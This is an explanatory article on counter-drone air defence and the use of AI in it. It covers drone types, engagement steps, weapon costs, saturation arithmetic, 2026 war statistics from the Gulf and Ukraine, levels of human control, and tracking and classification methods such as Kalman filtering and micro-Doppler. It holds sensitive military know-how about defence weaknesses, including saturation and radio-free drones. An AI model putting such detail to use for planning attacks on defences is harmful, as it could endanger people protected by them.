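# AI in counter-drone defence and the risk of an AI weapons arms race

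## What counter-drone defence is and what AI does in it

Counter-drone defence means finding hostile drones and stopping them before they can spy on a target or strike it. A counter-drone system, abbreviated in official papers as C-UAS or CUAS (counter-unmanned aircraft system), consists of sensors, weapons and the software that connects them. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress on that year's defence bill, lists the tasks as "locate, identify, track, and intercept". Air defence crews have long done the same against bombers and missiles. Counter-drone defence became a separate field because drones are small, slow and low-flying, which makes them hard for most radars to pick out, and because they have come in very large numbers since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Armed forces now use AI at several stages of the process,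 which has made counter-drone defence part of the debate over autonomous weapons.

### The drones

Three kinds of drone account for most of the problem. The first is the small quadcopter, the four-rotor camera drone that hobbyists, farmers and surveyors buy. It costs several hundred to a few thousand dollars, flies at perhaps 30 to 45 miles an hour and works within a few miles of its pilot. Soldiers use it to watch the enemy and to drop grenades. It can hover, move off suddenly and hover again, and a sensor can mistake it for a bird or a swaying tree, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (corrected July 2026), a study of how to defend American bases.

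A first-person-view drone, or FPV, is usually a stripped-down racing quadcopter with an explosive charge. The pilot watches live video from its camera and flies it into a vehicle, a bunker or a person. It typically costs several hundred dollars, reaches 60 miles an hour or more and has a range of roughly 5 to 15 miles. The aircraft is cheap, but each one that hits its target takes a crew of three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

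The one-way attack drone resembles a slow cruise missile. The best-known model is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. It is a propeller aircraft that cruises at about 115 miles an hour to a destination its crew programmed before launch. It can travel roughly 1,500 miles and costs about $35,000 to make, according to *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer. Robert Tollast's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK* (2026), published by the London defence institute RUSI, puts the price at $50,000 to $70,000. Some specialists call such weapons loitering munitions and reserve "drone" for aircraft that return, but most official papers use "drone" for both. Models of each kind vary widely, so all these figures are only rough guides.

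### One engagement in five steps

For example, a Shahed-type drone might fly at night toward a fuel depot defended by radars, cameras, jammers, a gun and some interceptor drones. An interceptor drone is a small, cheap drone that hits another drone in flight or explodes beside it. The defenders have to detect, track and identify the attacking drone, decide what to do about it, and defeat it.

Radar has the longest range of the ground sensors. The Congressional Budget Office gives a conservative six miles for radar against small drones, about 2.5 miles for receivers that scan for the radio link between drone and pilot, two miles for ordinary cameras in good light and 1.3 miles for heat-sensing ones. Microphones are cheap, but background noise easily confuses them. The radio receivers may not detect a Shahed at all, since a drone on a programmed route needs no pilot. Radar can detect a large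 drone from farther away than a small one, but the curve of the Earth hides distant low-flying objects from any radar on the ground. If the depot's radar detects the Shahed at six miles, the drone is about three minutes away at 115 miles an hour.

A single radar echo is not enough to aim a weapon. The radar has to detect the object repeatedly, and software combines the echoes into a track, which is a running estimate of position, speed and heading. This is fairly easy for rockets and mortar shells, which follow regular paths, but radars that track small drones need algorithms written for erratic flight. The Shahed flies more or less straight, so it is easier to track than a quadcopter.

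Next the defenders must identify the object they are tracking, which might be a flock of birds, a light aircraft or one of their own drones. Operators can point a camera at it and combine the image with the radar track and any radio signal. Doing this in software is called sensor fusion. A mistake can lead defenders to fire on their own side. In March 2026 air defences in Kuwait shot down three American F-15E fighters after misidentifying them, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026).

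The decision is whether to fire and with which weapon. Command-and-control software shows the air picture on one screen and may also rank the threats and suggest a weapon for each. James Page stresses in RUSI's *Clear Warning* (2026) that people in Israel's air defence still choose targets and weapons in real time, which among other things keeps them from wasting interceptors.

In the defeat step, the crew shoots at the drone or jams it, then checks whether that worked. Crews learn to use their longest-range weapons first to leave time for another try. By the time the drone is a mile from the depot, the crew can use only the gun and has about half a minute to do so. The US Army's LIDS, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), covers all five steps with radar, cameras, a jammer, interceptor drones and one command-and-control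 program.

### Means of defeat

Most of the entries below follow the Congressional Budget Office. The ranges for guns, missiles and interceptor drones come from the Oman Observer article, and the remark on what size of drone microwaves are suited to comes from Tollast.

| Means | How it stops the drone | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise or false signals break the radio link, within 1 to 2 miles (about 550 yards for a handheld jammer) | No effect on a drone that uses no radio link |
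| Guns | Bullets or shells, within about a mile | Very little time to fire; rounds that miss fall back to the ground |
| Missiles | A guided warhead, out to about 27 miles for the Patriot system | Most cost far more than the drone, and stocks run low |
| Interceptor drones | Collision or a nearby explosion, out to about 9 miles for the American Coyote | They depend on good radar and networks to find the target; debris falls below |
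| Lasers | A beam burns through the airframe | The beam must stay on one drone for tens of seconds |
| Microwaves | A pulse destroys the electronics | Works best on smaller drones; a stray pulse can wreck other electronics |

The weakness of jamming has mattered most in practice. A jammed quadcopter typically flies home, moves to a preset spot or hovers, which avoids an explosion overhead. But Russia and Ukraine now both fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, and others that follow preset waypoints, so there is no radio link to jam. Jammers can also target satellite navigation, but drone makers have responded to that too. CSIS reports that a Russian-built Geran-2 that came down in the United Arab Emirates carried a jam-resistant navigation unit. Where jamming fails, the defender has to hit the drone physically, and much of the demand for automation comes from the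 need to aim precisely in very little time.

The US Army has evidently sent lasers to the field, but as prototypes and in small numbers. Tollast describes 50-kilowatt lasers on American Stryker vehicles in Iraq around 2023, which performed poorly in the dust, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the Army sent four prototypes to the Middle East in February 2024. The Oman Observer article, however, describes lasers as still unused in the field.

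No single weapon works in every situation, so planners combine several in layers. For a base five miles square, the Congressional Budget Office proposes 4 radars, 12 sets of equipment for detecting and jamming radio links, 4 interceptor systems and 16 handheld jammers, which would cost $74 million to buy and install. A large enough attack could still overwhelm these defences.

### Three kinds of software that people call AI

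A machine-learning classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories. After training on enough recordings of drones, birds and lorries, it can take a new recording and estimate how likely it is to contain a drone. Two research surveys, *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (2025) and *Securing the Skies* (2025), cite machine-learning detectors for camera images, infrared and sound, and the first also cites them for radio signals. Classifiers are used mainly in the detect and identify steps, but they also help with tracking when a camera has to follow a small moving dot. Interceptor drones can carry classifiers too, so they can still recognise their targets on the final approach if jamming has cut their link to the ground.

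Automated fire control calculates where the target will be when the shot arrives and sends the result to the weapon. It is part of the defeat step, and also part of the decide step when the software matches weapons to targets. The basic calculation uses geometry and ballistics and doesn't need machine learning, though newer products combine them. For example, the Israeli SMASH rifle sight uses machine vision to help a soldier hit a drone, and Britain and Ukraine have worked together on Sky Sentinel, an AI-assisted gun turret.

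Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are trained on vast amounts of text to read and write language. In a command post, they can summarise reports, translate an ally's message or answer an operator's question about the air picture. They are best suited to supporting the person who makes the decisions. Small specialised programs are faster and more predictable at aiming a gun several times a second. When OpenAI, known for its language models, announced a counter-drone partnership with the weapons company Anduril in December 2024, it was entering a field that had until then relied on classifiers and fire control.

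These programs also fail in different ways. A classifier may mistake a bird for a drone, while a language model may give the operator a fluent but false summary. Test results for one are therefore poor evidence about the other, even when vendors call both AI.

### Degrees of human control

At the depot, the radar is tracking an object, the classifier rates it as very probably a Shahed, and an interceptor drone is ready on its launcher.

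With a human in the loop, the software proposes an engagement and the weapon does not fire until the operator approves. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it engages only targets an operator has selected. The weapon may still find, track, identify and rank targets, time the shot and guide the interceptor. One approval may also cover several drones, because the directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as one flight of enemy aircraft. A whole type of target, such as every Shahed that appears on a given night, does not qualify.

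Under supervised autonomy, also called human on the loop, the operator switches on the system, which then picks out the drone and launches an interceptor by itself. The operator watches and can stop it, but how useful this is depends on how much time there is. Three minutes is enough to look at a camera picture and call the interceptor off, but half a minute may not be when there are several drones on the screen.

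An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. At the depot, the crew would switch the system on at dusk and go to the shelter, and the interceptor would launch at anything the software classified as a hostile drone. The Department of Defense also counts supervised systems as autonomous weapons, because they fire unless somebody intervenes. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, distinguishes these weapons by a period after deployment in which they can apply force without direct human approval.

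The radar, launcher and interceptor can be identical in all of these cases. Some systems have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and an outsider could not easily tell from the equipment which one the crew had chosen. The terminology is also unsettled. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) criticises writers for routinely conflating the categories. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days.

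### Automated air defence before today's AI

Weapons that choose and shoot their own targets are decades older than the present wave of AI. The Soviet navy's AK-630M gun, in development from 1963, entered service in 1979, according to the *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021). The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, followed in 1980. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and engages targets by itself, and it can reportedly follow six at once, as Tom Watts told the British Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. Phalanx does this using rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as rules about a target's speed and heading. The Patriot missile system, which the US Army fielded in the 1980s, can also run automatically. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research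 Institute (SIPRI), uses Phalanx and Patriot as its examples of short-range and long-range air defence. These older designs are still in use, and in March 2026 a land version of Phalanx at the US embassy in Baghdad shot down two one-way attack drones.

PAX observes that these early systems raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than later autonomous weapons. Their setting probably explains much of this. A ship's gun fires for a few seconds, mostly over open water, at a missile that carries no people. A counter-drone system may operate beside a town and under airliners, using a learned classifier instead of hand-written rules. A program that steers an interceptor into a drone could also steer an attack drone into a truck. This raises the questions of whether a defensive use of AI stays defensive, and whether one state's better defences give its rivals a reason to automate their own weapons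 further, feeding an arms race that none of them intended.

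## Why cheap drones push defenders towards automation

Cost and lack of time both lead armed forces to give software more of an air defence crew's work. A defender who fires expensive missiles at cheap drones may run out of missiles while the attacker still has drones, and a crew that can comfortably stop one drone may fail against ten that arrive together. Cheaper weapons reduce the cost problem without changing who decides to fire, but they do much less about the shortage of time, which is the main argument for automation.

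### The price of stopping one drone

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to stop one attacking drone, divided by what that drone cost. A ratio above 1 means the defender spends more than the attacker. *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (Neuman and Lonsdorf, 2026), an NPR report, puts the price of a Shahed-136 at $20,000 to $50,000. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, according to CSIS. Firing one Patriot at one Shahed gives a ratio of between 80 and 200, depending on the Shahed's price.

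Interceptor drones let the defender spend less than the attacker instead of more. CSIS prices the Ukrainian ones at $2,000 to $4,000 and cites Ukrainian officials for a success rate above 60 per cent. Suppose that each launch has a 60 per cent chance of a hit, independent of earlier launches, and that the crew keeps launching until one hits. The crew then needs about 1.7 launches on average (1/0.6), so stopping a Shahed costs roughly $3,300 to $6,700, between a fifteenth and a third of what the attacker paid for it.

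The Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System, a guided rocket that American fighter jets have fired at drones, falls between these extremes. Bloomberg's *Iran's Missile Math* (2026) gives its price as $20,000 to $30,000, plus the cost of flying the jet.

| Weapon | Cost per Shahed stopped | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, one missile | $4 million | 80 to 200 |
| Guided rocket, one shot, without the jet's costs | $20,000 to $30,000 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
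| Interceptor drone, 60% success | $3,300 to $6,700 | 0.07 to 0.33 |

Interceptor drones would keep their cost advantage even if they hit their targets much less often. In the least favourable case, where a $4,000 interceptor is used against a $20,000 Shahed, the defender breaks even with one hit in five launches.

Analysts disagree about how often defenders fire Patriots at Shaheds. The evidence comes from the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded with drones and missiles against Israel, the Gulf states and American bases. *The costs and failures of air defence in the Iran conflict* (2026), from the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, says that Gulf states fired hundreds of Patriots at Shaheds in the first month. Cancian and Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* (2026) says that defenders generally did not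 use Patriots against drones and relied on helicopters, fighter jets and short-range ground weapons. James Page, writing for RUSI, reports estimates that defenders spent about 28 times what the drones cost, based mainly on the experience of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). At NPR's prices, that is between $560,000 and $1.4 million per Shahed. This is far more than defenders would have spent using only rockets and guns, and far less than they would have spent using only Patriots, so a mixture seems likely. The figure of 80 to 200 times the drone's cost, for a Patriot fired at a Shahed, therefore describes the worst case and probably not the usual one.

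### Damage avoided and missiles in stock

The ratio compares the costs of two weapons but leaves out the value of the drone's target. *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026), a study for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington think tank, cites a Pentagon assessment that a single Iranian strike on the US Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain did about $200 million in damage. To prevent a hit that costly, a $4 million missile pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the hit by more than two percentage points, even before counting the lives of the people in the building. A drone headed for empty desert, however, may not be worth even a $2,000 interceptor.

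The cost-exchange ratio also doesn't account for how fast each side can replace what it fires. A rich country can afford a bad ratio for some time but still run out of missiles. Lockheed Martin builds about 650 of the latest Patriot missiles a year, and only half go to American forces, according to Cancian and Park in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (2026). They expect American stocks to take three years or more to return to their prewar level, and write that "the problem today isn't money; it's time". In July the US Army expanded its contract with Lockheed to $58 billion over seven years, but new production lines take years to reach full output. An analyst cited by Bloomberg believes Russia can build several hundred Shahed-type drones a day.

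American interceptor stocks have fallen sharply. The US fired an estimated 1,060 to 1,430 of its roughly 2,330 Patriots in the 39 days before the April ceasefire, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Fighting resumed in the summer, and by late July between 759 and 827 Patriots were left, according to Korte (2026) in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes. Stocks of THAAD, a longer-range interceptor that costs about $12 million, had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278. In late August, AP's *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* put the number of Patriots used at about 1,500. On 10 November, as President Trump considered resuming the war, *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) described a few American stocks as "critically short".

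Drones probably account for only a small part of this loss. The United States used Patriot and THAAD mainly against ballistic missiles, for which there are "no good alternatives", according to Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* (2026). Cheap counter-drone weapons help by keeping Patriots free for that task. Guns already do some of this work. RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War* (2026) estimates that the American-led coalition fired 509,500 rounds from guns in those 16 days for about $25 million, against at least $19 billion for missile interceptors.

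### How a crew runs out of time

Saturation means sending more targets at once than a defence can engage in the time available. Suppose several Shaheds approach the fuel depot together, flying at 185 km/h (51 metres a second). If radar detects them 10 km away, the crew has about 195 seconds. Suppose also that the crew can manage only one engagement at a time, and that each takes 60 seconds, from picking a drone on the screen to confirming that the shot worked. The crew can then complete three engagements before the drones arrive, so in a wave of ten, seven reach the depot.

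The number of engagements one crew can complete is the detection distance divided by the drone's speed and then by the time per engagement, rounded down. More crews multiply the result. The defenders stop that many drones only if every shot hits. With a 60 per cent success rate, three engagements bring down 1.8 drones on average, and the chance of stopping a whole wave of three is only about 22 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

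Software can shorten only some of the 60 seconds. As an illustration, suppose the crew spends 40 of them identifying the drone, choosing a weapon and approving the shot, and the interceptor's flight takes the other 20. If software does the preparation and the operator only has to check and approve, the 40 seconds might fall to 10. If nobody has to approve, they might fall almost to zero.

| Situation | Seconds available | Seconds per engagement | Drones engaged |
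|---|---|---|---|
| One crew without software help | 195 | 60 | 3 |
| One crew; software proposes, operator approves | 195 | 30 | 6 |
| Automatic engagement | 195 | 20 | 9 |
| Three crews without software help | 195 | 60 | 9 |
| One crew, drones twice as fast | 97 | 60 | 1 |
| Any number of crews, drones detected at 3 km | 58 | 60 | 0 |
| Automatic engagement, drones detected at 3 km | 58 | 20 | 2 |

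Against drones detected at 10 km, adding two crews achieves as much as removing the operator's approval. The extra crews cost more in wages and training, and they need some way to avoid all shooting at the same drone, but defenders can still choose them over automation. Adding unaided crews no longer helps when the time available is shorter than one crew needs for an engagement. With 58 seconds left, a hundred unaided crews would be no better than one, because none could finish an engagement. A crew with good software could still approve one shot, and an automatic system could fire two.

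Such late detection happens in practice. Thomas Karako, a missile defence specialist at CSIS, told Neuman and Lonsdorf that Shaheds are not very hard to shoot down once a defender sees them, but that "they may cross the horizon relatively late". The time a defender has to decide therefore depends as much on radar and terrain as on the number of drones.

### Iran's drone attacks in 2026

The Iran war tested these defences on a large scale. CSIS counted 1,422 drones detected over the UAE between 1 and 8 March, about two thirds of all the drones in its data. On 1 March, the second day of the war and the first in the data, Iran launched 867 drones and 339 missiles at the region. After that, the daily total of drones and missiles stayed between 190 and 392.

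Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the UAE's defence ministry published the same total of 1,422 drones and said it had intercepted 1,342, or about 94 per cent, leaving 80 not intercepted. The ministry's figure appears to be a running total from the start of the war, so the dates in the CSIS count may be slightly too narrow. After 9 March the ministry published only detections, and one expert suggested that it wanted to protect operational secrets. Cancian and Park say Gulf states reported interception rates of 80 to 90 per cent, which the United States had not independently verified. Cicurel puts the rate for all Iranian missiles and drones above 90 per cent.

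Even so, drones did a lot of damage. By late March, Cicurel had counted more than 180 drone hits and more than 90 ballistic missile hits. Iran had launched about 3,770 drones and 1,560 ballistic missiles by then, so roughly 5 per cent of the drones and 6 per cent of the missiles hit something. Drones made more hits because Iran launched more of them, and these totals do not support Cicurel's claim that drones evaded interception at higher rates than missiles.

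The deadliest drone strike on American forces killed six US service members at an operations centre in Kuwait on 1 March. RUSI says the weapon was very likely a Shahed-136 and reports a suspicion that small quadcopters had scouted the site. Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment told Neuman and Lonsdorf that American bases in the Gulf lacked a cheap last layer of defence on the ground, which could be as simple as a heavy machine gun. Page partly blames poor identification and crews' limited ability to choose among weapons for the drones that got through. Better software or better training might help with those problems, but neither would provide the missing layer of defence.

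Attacks continued after these first weeks, though at a lower rate. By 4 May the UAE had engaged 2,260 drones, 549 ballistic missiles and 29 cruise missiles since the start of the war, according to ministry figures reported in the Arabic-language newspaper Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026). Jalal's independent tally in *DATA* is close, with 2,221 drones sent against the UAE by 7 April. Jalal counted more than 7,911 Iranian and Iran-linked projectiles across 13 countries and theatres, 68 per cent of them drones. Vasundharadevi's *Kuwait engages 24 Iranian drones in latest attack* reports that Kuwait engaged 24 drones in one night in June. The UAE shot one down over its waters at the end of August, according to ABC News' *United Arab Emirates says it has intercepted an Iranian drone* (2026).

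However, the war was a limited test of saturation. Cicurel points out that Iran spread its fire over more than a dozen countries, so it never concentrated enough fire on any one country to overwhelm its defences consistently. The high interception rates might not hold against an attacker who sent several hundred drones at a single city.

### Ukraine's interceptor drones

Ukraine has faced such attacks for years and relies mostly on cheap interceptors to counter them. Ukrainian officials say the country produced more than 100,000 in 2025, and its defence ministry reported deliveries of nearly 950 a day in December, according to CSIS. At that rate, Ukraine receives more interceptors in a day than Lockheed builds Patriot missiles in a year. RUSI puts the price of a Ukrainian interceptor at about $1,000, which is lower than the CSIS figure, perhaps because models differ.

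The success rate of more than 60 per cent also comes from Ukrainian officials, and it cannot apply to all the interceptors built. *A war of drones*, a data analysis by Andriy Harasym, Nadja Kelm and Nikita Holovinskyi (2026) for the Ukrainian outlet Texty, reports that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May 2026, a small number beside the 100,000 built. Many interceptors presumably were still in storage, were used for training or never got near a target, and the officials' rate probably covers only those that got near one. If only one interceptor in ten hit its target, each kill would cost $20,000 to $40,000 at the CSIS prices, about as much as a Shahed and at most a hundredth of the price of a Patriot.

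Interceptors are one part of a defence that also uses aircraft, missiles, gun crews on trucks and jamming. In March 2026 Ukraine claimed to be stopping about 90 per cent of Shaheds by all these means. Russia then introduced large numbers of jet-powered drones, which are much faster than the propeller-driven Shahed. According to *A war of drones*, it launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the gap between launches and interceptions widened.

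In October, Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, or 75 per cent, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. Ukraine destroyed 89 per cent of the conventional Shaheds but 66 per cent of the jet-powered ones. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten of the drones launched were jet-powered.

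Ukraine's results have improved since. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in one week in late November Ukrainian forces shot down 77 per cent of the jets and stopped 91 per cent of other drones. They still failed to shoot down 255 jets, compared with about 70 other drones that they failed to stop. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that on 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, gave a rate of 80 per cent for jets and called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation". All these rates come from a government at war, which has reasons to present its defences favourably. But it admits that it does worse against jets, which makes that part of its account more credible.

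### How much automation the evidence supports

Trained pilots fly many of Ukraine's interceptors, so Ukraine gained most of the cost advantage with people still guiding the weapons. CSIS lists sensor fusion and large numbers of trained operators in dedicated units among the main reasons for Ukraine's success. When Gulf states wanted help in March, Ukraine offered equipment and also sent 228 specialists. Cheap weapons in large numbers can evidently defeat most propeller-driven drones without full autonomy.

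People can also save ammunition by choosing the weapon for each target, as they do in Israel. RUSI reports that Ukrainian advisers in the Gulf were astonished to see coalition air defences "firing thoughtlessly", and cites the use of eight Patriots against one drone as unsustainable. Software that tracks which targets already have a missile on the way could also prevent some of this waste, but an automatic system with badly chosen settings could fire all of a launcher's missiles at decoys faster than any crew could.

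The strongest reason for more automation is that pilots are scarce. If each pilot guides one interceptor at a time, the number of pilots on duty limits how many drones a defence can engage in a wave, however many interceptors it has. Software that steers the interceptor on its final approach would make each pilot's job quicker and easier to learn. With this partial automation, a person can still choose the target. CSIS recommends AI that improves accuracy and makes operators more efficient, and advises the US military against pursuing "autonomy as an abstract concept".

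Defenders can also gain time by detecting drones earlier. In the depot example, detecting them at 20 km would double the number of engagements. Cicurel urges the United States to send more radar aircraft to the Gulf because they can detect low-flying drones from above. Defenders can also reduce the number of drones that take off, and Bruegel recommends striking the factories that make them. American and Israeli bombing cut Iran's ballistic missile launches from over 430 on the first day to fewer than 30 a day in the second week. Bombing works less well against drones because a crew can launch a Shahed from a rail on a pickup truck and drive away.

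Jet-powered drones strengthen the case for automation because they leave less time for each decision. But they also outrun interceptors designed to catch propeller aircraft, and software cannot make up for an interceptor that is too slow. *A war of drones* blames the summer's setback on Ukrainian leaders who failed to anticipate the jets, and calls for faster interceptors and the infrastructure to use them. Once defenders have fast enough interceptors, the time a person takes to approve each shot will matter more, especially where radar detects the jets only a few kilometres away.

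## How software detects, tracks and identifies a drone

Crews have little warning time and spend much of it working out what an object is and where it is heading. Software now does much of this work. Its labels, such as "drone" or "bird", are often its least reliable output, because a classifier that does very well on the drones and weather in its training data can do badly on others.

### What each sensor adds

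A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. The strength of an echo depends on the object's radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how much radio energy it sends back. *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (Dickerson, Kearney and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cross-section of 0.12 square metres, with some readings below 0.01, for a six-rotor drone flown past a commercial radar at a test site in North Carolina. A light aircraft's cross-section is usually at least ten times that average. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so if one object has a hundredth of another's cross-section, a radar can detect it at only about a third of the distance.

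A more sensitive radar has a longer range, but it also picks up more birds. Rahman and Robertson (2018), in *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, point out that birds are about the size of small drones and fly at similar heights and speeds, so radar cross-section alone is not enough to tell them apart. When a drone flies low, its echo also mixes with echoes from trees and buildings. Radars normally filter out echoes from stationary objects, but this can also remove a hovering quadcopter because it hardly moves.

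Radio receivers can identify a drone by its link to the pilot. They measure properties of the signal such as frequency, bandwidth and timing, and compare these with a library of known drones, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's short public guide *Counter-UAS Operations* (2026). Unlike the other sensors, receivers with several antennas can also locate the controller, and so the pilot. The guide notes that mobile-phone links are becoming more common, as are fibre links, which these receivers cannot detect.

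Microphones don't need a clear line of sight, but their range is short. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage, 2026) describes a detector built using 71 hours of drone sound and 380 hours of background noise. When set to give a false alarm on 1 per cent of one-second clips without a drone, it detected 99 per cent of clips from drones within 50 metres, 52 per cent at 100 to 150 metres and 3 per cent at 150 to 200 metres. The drones tested were small commercial models, and the petrol engine of a Shahed is audible from much farther away.

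Cameras give the most detail, including a drone's shape and sometimes its load. Infrared cameras work at night because they pick up heat. But a distant drone may fill only a few pixels. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) cites tests of tracking programs on infrared video. The best result was 68 per cent on one set of recordings and 36 per cent on another with more tiny drones and busier city backgrounds.

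### Tracking by prediction and correction

Each radar reading contains some error, and the drone moves between readings. The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, deals with both problems by repeating two steps. It predicts where the object should be now, then corrects the prediction when a new reading arrives. For a single quantity such as distance, the correction is:

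new estimate = x + K(z − x), where K = P / (P + R)

Here x is the predicted distance and z is the distance the sensor has just measured. P is the variance of the prediction, meaning the square of its typical error, and R is the variance of the sensor's reading. K, the Kalman gain, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading. A precise sensor has a small R, which brings K close to 1 and the estimate close to the reading, while a poor sensor brings K close to 0 and leaves the estimate near the prediction.

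Suppose a Shahed is flying straight at the depot's radar at a known speed of 50 metres a second, and the last estimate put it 5,000 metres away, with a typical error of 24 metres. Two seconds later the filter predicts x = 4,900 metres. The drone may have sped up or slowed down slightly, so the prediction's typical error grows to 30 metres, which makes P = 900. The radar's typical error is 40 metres, so R = 1,600 and K = 900/2,500 = 0.36. The radar now measures 4,950 metres. The new estimate is 4,900 + 0.36 × (4,950 − 4,900) = 4,918 metres.

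The correction also reduces the variance to (1 − K) × P = 576, so the typical error is 24 metres again. The filter can hold the error at 24 metres even though individual radar readings are off by 40 metres, because each estimate draws on all the earlier readings.

A real tracker estimates position and speed in three dimensions, using the same formula with matrices in place of single numbers. It also needs a rule for predicting motion, the simplest being that the object keeps its present speed and heading. In the North Carolina test, some of the positions the radar reported were more than 150 metres off. Dickerson and colleagues suspect that the radar's built-in tracker stuck too closely to its predicted course when the drone turned sharply or slowed down.

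Before using a reading, the software checks whether it could plausibly belong to the track, a step engineers call gating. In the depot example, the typical gap between prediction and reading is 50 metres (the square root of P + R), and about 95 per cent of genuine readings should fall within 98 metres of the prediction. The reading of 4,950 metres passes this test. If the reading were 4,600 metres, the filter would reject it and continue with its prediction until a plausible reading arrived.

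### Matching tracks from several sensors

When a radar and a camera both report an object, the software has to work out whether it is the same one. It first converts both reports to the same map coordinates and time. It can then treat the camera's reading like another radar reading. If the reading passes the gate, the software uses it to correct the same track, with R set to the camera's accuracy.

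Several drones close together make this harder, because more than one pairing may pass. Suppose the radar has tracks at 1,000 and 1,060 metres, and a second sensor reports objects at 1,050 and 1,120 metres. The closest pair is 1,060 and 1,050, but choosing it leaves a gap of 120 metres between the other two. Pairing 1,000 with 1,050 and 1,060 with 1,120 gives gaps of 50 and 60 metres, a better fit overall. Tracking programs therefore often compare whole sets of pairings and choose the set with the smallest total of squared gaps, after allowing for each sensor's expected error. The two similar gaps also suggest that one sensor is out of alignment.

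Dickerson and colleagues measured the effect of fusion by combining their radar with radio receivers on towers, which located the drone from small differences in when its signal reached each tower. The raw radio positions were off by 472 metres on average, largely because some were wildly wrong. Gating cut the average error to 26 metres but left readings for only 58 per cent of the flight. The radar, after similar checks, had an average error of 21 metres over 77 per cent of the flight. The fused track covered the whole flight with an average error of 22 metres, so fusion improved coverage but not accuracy. The conditions were favourable, since there was only one drone and it carried a transmitter that the receivers could detect. The researchers had also tuned the filter using the drone's true positions.

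Fusion can also pass on mistakes. In *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), which tracked people, not drones, the camera made up for objects the radar missed, but a false object from the radar became a false person in the combined track. On a network running command-and-control software such as Anduril's Lattice, an error like this could appear on every connected screen.

### Telling a drone from a bird

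Radar can distinguish drones from birds by the movement of their parts. An echo returns at a slightly higher frequency than the radar sent out if the object is approaching, and at a slightly lower one if it is receding. This shift, the Doppler effect, gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar. On a spinning rotor, one blade moves towards the radar while the opposite one moves away, both much faster than the drone itself. The blades therefore add a flickering spread of frequencies, which engineers call micro-Doppler, around the main echo.

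Rahman and Robertson give a typical rotor speed of about 100 turns a second. At that rate, the tip of a 13-centimetre blade moves at about 82 metres a second (2π × 0.13 × 100), while the drone itself may be flying at 10 metres a second. They recorded three drones and four trained birds of prey at short distances, at most about 170 metres. None of the birds beat its wings more than about 10 times a second, and the patterns from the drones and the birds were clearly different.

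The echo from the plastic blades was about 30 decibels weaker than the echo from the body, or roughly a thousandth as strong. Under the fourth-power rule, and with everything else equal, the blade echo would fade out at less than a fifth of the distance of the body echo. A radar may therefore track an object for some time before it can tell whether the object is a drone, which uses up part of the crew's warning time.

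Recognising the type of drone is harder than ruling out a bird. *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar* (2026) reports that half a second of data contained four wingbeats from a bird but at least 80 rotor cycles from a drone. With a strong signal, the classifier recognised birds about 99 per cent of the time. It chose correctly among three types of drone only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

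Software usually classifies camera images with a convolutional neural network. Its early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the boxes the network draws around drones match the boxes that people drew on the same images. On a new image, the network gives each box it draws a confidence score, and the software discards boxes below a chosen threshold. The same kind of network can classify radar data once software has turned the micro-Doppler into an image that plots frequency against time.

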